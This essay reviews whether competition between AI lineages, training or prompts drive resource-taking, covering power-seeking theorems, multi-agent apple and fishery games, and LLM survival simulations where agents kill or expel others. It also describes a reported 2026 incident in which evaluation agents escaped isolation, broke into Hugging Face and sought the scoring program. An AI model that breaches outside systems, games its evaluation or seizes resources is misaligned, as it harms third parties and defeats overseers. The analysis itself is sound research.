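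This is a framework for making predictions, not an experimental result. It explains how a resource-gathering habit could persist, but not how often one would form. The family trees and takeover times used to describe bred populations apply little to it, because patterns have no offspring and several can gain influence at once. The closest parallel is a classifier system, in which rules gain or lose credit for what they do.

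### How far training resembles evolution

Lineages compete in population-based training, but a procedure outside the networks copies the winners, so a network's spread is not evidence that it has any interest in being copied.

Boudry makes a broader version of this point, quoting the researcher Eric Drexler's statement that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures". Boudry concludes that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on doing so. This conclusion is too strong if Hendrycks is right that users' choices affect which models developers keep and build on. But this effect would come from the market rather than from how a single network trains.

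Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related analogy that some writers draw between the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, and the rapid rise of human civilization. Pope argues that the analogy fails because evolution loses most of what each animal learns when the animal dies. Human culture partly removed that obstacle, which gradient training never had because what a network learns stays in its weights.

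Two replies dispute parts of Pope's argument. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that its account of evolutionary history is misleading. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to ruling out every use of evolution as evidence about AI, because the same standard would exclude most other historical comparisons. The dispute is about abilities rather than motives, so settling it would not show whether agents will take resources. But Pope's distinction does matter for lineages, because a copied network inherits everything its parent learned. Learning can therefore change a lineage's behaviour long before competition removes its rivals.

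Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give a simple model of the difference. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and only members that chose it reproduce. The first action succeeds with probability p, and a lineage's members choose it with probability f. The lineage grows fastest if f = p. Otherwise its average loss in logarithmic growth per generation is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

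If p is 0.7 and most members belong to a lineage with f = 0.5, the loss is about 0.082. A lineage with the best behaviour would typically need about 84 generations to grow from one member in a thousand to half of the population, and about 168 if it started from one in a million. Members of a lineage that learns can improve directly, without a rare type having to spread first.

Learning optimizes for whatever the evaluator measures. Lo and Zhao prove that when the evaluator has the wrong target, more search makes agents reach that target faster. Natural selection acts on actual growth and may eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. This suggests that what training rewards will usually shape an agent's behaviour sooner than competition between lineages does, although their model isn't about resource-taking.

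Language models also begin by learning from human writing, and natural selection has no close parallel to this. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that this early exposure to concepts such as honesty makes those concepts more likely to shape a model's motivations. But human writing also contains a lot of greed and ambition, which a model could imitate without any selection for resource-taking.

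### Resources as a means to most goals

The usefulness argument, usually called instrumental convergence, applies to a single agent that makes a single plan. In the small decision graph below, an agent first chooses between shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it can then choose any of three outcomes:

```
Start ---> Off
  |
  +------> On ---> A
            |----> B
            +----> C
```

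Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up and assigns a different value to each of the four final outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four values to the outcomes. The highest value goes to Off in 6 of them and to A, B or C in the other 18. Staying on is therefore the best first move for three quarters of these goals, even though none of them includes survival as an aim.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define a state's power, roughly, as the average value an agent could obtain from that state over many possible goals. If the four values are random numbers between 0 and 1, this average is 3/4 for On and 1/2 for Off. In environments with suitable symmetries, the best plan for most goals keeps more options open.

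The result depends on how one counts the options. If A, B and C were counted as a single outcome, staying on would be best for only half the goals. Turner and colleagues also give counterexamples in which the move that leads to more power is no more likely to be best.

The original theorem assumed that agents plan perfectly, which trained networks do not. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this with the weaker assumption that changing some setting can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. For example, suppose an agent often makes mistakes but is more likely to choose outcomes it values more. If it treats all four outcomes alike apart from their values, it will still end up at A, B or C three quarters of the time on average over the 24 assignments.

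Training doesn't pick goals at random, however. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that has learned one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can.

If training never involved any of the graph's four outcomes, swapping their values doesn't change the training rewards. All 24 assignments of values therefore remain possible, and 18 of them favour staying on. If developers had rewarded the agent for shutting down in similar situations, many of those assignments would no longer fit the training rewards. The result also doesn't cover an agent that has learned a set of habits instead of a goal.

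In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open later. But Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Taking a rival's compute might give an agent more options, but a risky attempt would leave more to chance, so these two tendencies can conflict.

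*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but questions how much it predicts. Without knowing an agent's goals, one can't always say which of two options gives it more power, since more compute and more freedom to act, for example, may help with different goals. The prediction is stronger if an agent has a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. The argument for instrumental convergence depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the leading accounts of this don't support the alarming conclusions.

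None of these arguments that AI systems would seek power depends on a population. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues from the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not from any resemblance between AI systems and humans. This is his reply to the objection that humans seek power only because of their evolutionary history. Evidence that one lineage took over a training run therefore neither strengthens nor weakens his argument.

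### When lineages would affect behaviour

Competition between lineages would make resource-taking more common if three conditions held together. Agents would have to differ in how much they take, and pass those differences on to their copies. The number of copies would have to depend on the resources an agent holds. And agents would need some way to change how much they hold or how often they reproduce. The systems described earlier meet these conditions to very different degrees:

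| System | Inherited differences in resource-taking | Do copies depend on resources held? | What members can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes, on processor time and memory | Their own and rivals' use of processors |
| Hayek | Yes, in how programs bid and act | Yes, on money | Their bids and actions |
| Token market | Only in how much agents spend | Yes, on profit | Their own answers |
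| Population-based training | None; networks can't take compute | Only indirectly, if more training raises scores | Their own scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Possible, because agents edit their own code | No, on test scores and number of children | Their own code and scores |

The token market shows that the second condition is not enough. Copying depended on money, but agents could keep more of it only by writing less, so selection produced agents that wrote less rather than agents that stole.

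Recent language models can meet part of the first condition. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can copy itself with variations that its copies inherit, in an environment that supplies the computing and training. But a lineage can also start copying itself perfectly, and it then stops evolving. Inherited variation also need not include differences in how copies take resources.

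Developers could quickly change the third condition by redesigning a system. For example, they could let agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit the code that chooses parents, or let one of the competing models in population-based training decide which models to copy.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to have measurable criteria for when a group of agents can evolve. A direct test would be to run the same agents under two rules, one that gives more copies to agents holding more compute and one that assigns copies at random. If resource-taking increased over many generations only under the first rule, selection between lineages would be the likely cause. If it were equally common under both rules from the start, the agents' earlier training or their instructions would be a better explanation.

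## Observed resource-taking by trained agents

In most experiments where trained agents share a scarce resource, agents are not copied for holding more of it. If they take from one another anyway, the cause must be the reward they learned from, their instructions, or the human writing that language models imitate.

### Fighting over apples

The early experiments used reinforcement learning in simple video games. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to collect apples on a small grid. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. Each agent had its own neural network and learned for 40 million steps, and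 the experimenters never copied one agent over the other.

The agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They fired little when apples were very plentiful, because a single agent couldn't have collected them all.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents and found that those that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, since removing a rival helps an agent only later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 25 steps away counts for 78 percent of an apple now, but with a factor of 0.9 it counts for only 7 percent. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, probably because the extra practice helped them dodge more than it helped them aim.

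Larger networks also made the agents more aggressive in the apple-picking game, but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack, where two agents earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so the extra capacity helped with the more difficult behaviour in each game.

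### From a shared orchard to private territory

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which twelve agents can exhaust a shared supply of apples. The probability that an apple grows back is 10 percent per step if more than four others are nearby, 1 percent if only one or two are, and zero if none are. One hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again with no direct reward. All twelve agents learned separately, and none was a copy of a more successful one.

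Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents moved around, found plenty of apples and learned not to use the beam. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. As a result, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove one another with the beam. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples recovered, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

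In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It drove the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did. When all the agents had beams and walls divided the map into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards. The other agents never caught up when one region was richer than the rest, but the first agent's lead was temporary when the regions were equal. No agent gained such a lead when the regions had more entrances or the map had no walls.

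This agent came to control most of a shared resource without leaving any descendants. Reward is enough to explain the behaviour in both studies, because each agent learned only from the apples it collected, and removing rivals sometimes left more apples for it. Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than those that didn't, whatever the others did, but the group did best when seven of the twelve agents didn't use it.

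### Language models sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) moved this problem to language models by introducing a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake of fish, a pasture for their sheep, or an environment that their factories pollute, and each agent decides privately how much to take every month. All five run on the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), so they have a common origin from the start, but they can still overfish at one another's expense.

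Slight overfishing is enough to empty the lake. In a recent version, the fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake holds 100 units and five agents take 10 each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, the stock after regrowth falls to 80, then to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake.

Agents may therefore overfish because they fail to predict the result, rather than to deprive the others. One GovSim prompt addresses this by giving each agent the amount everyone can take before the stock starts to shrink.

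*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used this fishery to study agents that write their own laws. The agents propose and vote on short computer programs that can limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, and a run lasts up to twelve rounds. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every condition. The models received no further training, and successful agents left no copies.

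| Supply of fish | Runs completed without starvation, no laws | Runs completed without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for all five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls until it can feed only four | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is suggestive, but it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Adding a reserve of 100 units to the poorest fishery raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. As in the apple games, there was less pressure to remove members when there was more to share.

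Expelling a member leaves more fish for the rest, much as a beam leaves more apples. To see what affected these votes, Rehm gave the models the same law repeatedly and changed only the accompanying text. With the fishery at its poorest, the share of votes in favour of the voter's own removal changed as follows:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Votes for the voter's own removal |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
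| A duty to the community | 91% |
| Act in your own interest | 2.5% |

The self-interest note also raised approval for removing another agent by 13 percentage points on average. Agents approved a law 8.3 percent of the time when it would remove a member immediately and a preview named that member. They approved it 54.7 percent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so the agents had not simply overlooked it.

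### Killing for energy

Agents take resources more directly in the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). They move around a grid, collect energy and die when it runs out. They can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt gives them no goal, but it lists all of these actions and describes killing as a way to get energy.

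In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and there was no other energy to find. The published percentages imply six trials per condition:

| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Five other models | 0 of 6 each | 0 of 6 each |

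The "game" prompt added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The drop for GPT-4o is large, but with so few trials, a gap at least this wide in either direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Changing "attack and kill" to "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" made little difference in preliminary tests.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. This is plausible, but they had no model trained without such writing for comparison. All eight models were trained on large amounts of human text, yet five never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five of the six standard trials. Imitation of human text may explain why models can produce both responses, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared.

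Competition between lineages can't explain these attacks. Reproduction requires 150 units of energy, and the two agents had only 40 between them, so a successful attacker still could not have reproduced. It could have survived at most about 20 more steps. In longer runs with up to 60 agents, energy from an attack could have helped an agent reproduce. But the offspring ran on the same model with the same standing instructions, so selection had little variation to act on.

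The resource in *The Energy Society* (2026) is closer to compute. Each agent has a budget of tokens, which it uses up by reasoning and acting, and it stops operating when the tokens run out. When the experimenters changed the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began donating tokens to reactivate others, and some shut themselves down by doing so.

### Wording and training

Experiments that change only the prompt measure the effect of wording, because the model's weights stay the same. Adding a single sentence sharply changed both GPT-4o's attacks and the votes in Rehm's fishery. A high rate of resource-taking under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a fixed disposition.

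When models behave differently under the same prompt, the difference must come from the models themselves. Training is a likely cause, but the models also differ in size, design and data. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to compare one model before and after a particular stage of training, which neither Rehm nor Masumori and Ikegami did.

The apple games give cleaner evidence about training because those agents began without human text or instructions. The experimenters could change how fast apples grew, retrain the agents and see how their behaviour changed.

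### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

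About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Each agent had to break into a target program by using one specified weakness. The evaluation's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and many hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the automatic scoring worked. METR used AI models to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

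| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. The AI models picked one main reason for each agent, choosing understanding the scoring for about 60 percent of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

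Trying to get a good score explains most of this better than a general drive to gain resources. The agents were trying to influence how a program credited their work, as Eurisko's H59 did when it added its own name to the list of discoverers. The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials also fit the power-seeking theorems, since extra access is useful for many goals. But that access was also useful for the immediate goal of passing the evaluation.

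The agents' instructions explain less of this behavior, because the task allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside its scope. However, some followed assignments from other agents, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

These agents took access from an outside company and shared what they found with one another, rather than competing for a shared budget. Some risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and METR noticed no agents that took advantage of the others' work without contributing.

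Most of the attackers were copies of one model, but OpenAI had launched these copies, and METR describes no rule that gave successful agents more of them. The model's dominance therefore doesn't show that a lineage took over. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't rule out that selection among earlier versions of the model contributed.

### Studies that change who gets copied

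*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to directly testing whether competition between lineages increases resource-taking. It used population-based training on 50 agents, which played in groups of five.

In Harvest, one of their two games, apples grow back only near other apples, as in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues. In the other, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean up waste, which earns them nothing. When copying was based on each agent's own score, groups ended with a total of about zero in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what they get by grabbing apples as fast as possible.

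Wang and colleagues then gave the agents a small extra network that produced an internal reward based on how well everyone in the group was doing. The weights of this network evolved too:

| Internal reward evolved for | Players in each group | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No internal reward | Random | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| No internal reward | Similarly cooperative | The same |
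| Each agent's own score | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent's own score | Similarly cooperative | Very high |
| The group's total score | Random | About equally high |

The third and fifth rows are the most useful comparison. Both have the same game and random grouping, but selecting internal rewards for the group's total led to much more restraint. The selection criterion can therefore affect how much agents take, at least when selection shapes the rewards they learn from.

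The comparison is partly confounded because all five players in the fifth row also shared the same internal reward network. Every version also copied agents' main networks according to each agent's own score, so no control used random copying. Competition between lineages isn't needed to explain the poor results in the first row, since the twelve agents in the earlier orchard also stripped the map without any copying.

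Selection among language-model agents doesn't consistently favour taking. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. The better-performing half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations under this rule, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to shift strategies in a particular direction when rewriting them, regardless of which agents survived.

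*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection with a Moran process. Its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. The study found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

The games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) include one with a shared resource. Simulated users choose a model and either a selfish or a collective attitude for their agents, and less successful users imitate more successful ones for 2,000 generations. This imitation could make selfish agents more common even if no model learned to take more of the resource.

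Other comparisons change several conditions at once. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) put agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a world where they die if they run out of food. Its experiments on survival pressure used a 9 by 9 grid, while those on sexual selection used a 7 by 7 grid and a different version of the software. A difference in aggression between them could come from the type of pressure, the grid size or the software version.

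No published study appears to have let agents take resources from one another and then compared copying the richest agents with copying at random. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market had a control with random copying, but its agents could not take anything. Wang and colleagues' agents could strip the orchard and penalize one another, but that experiment had no control with random copying.
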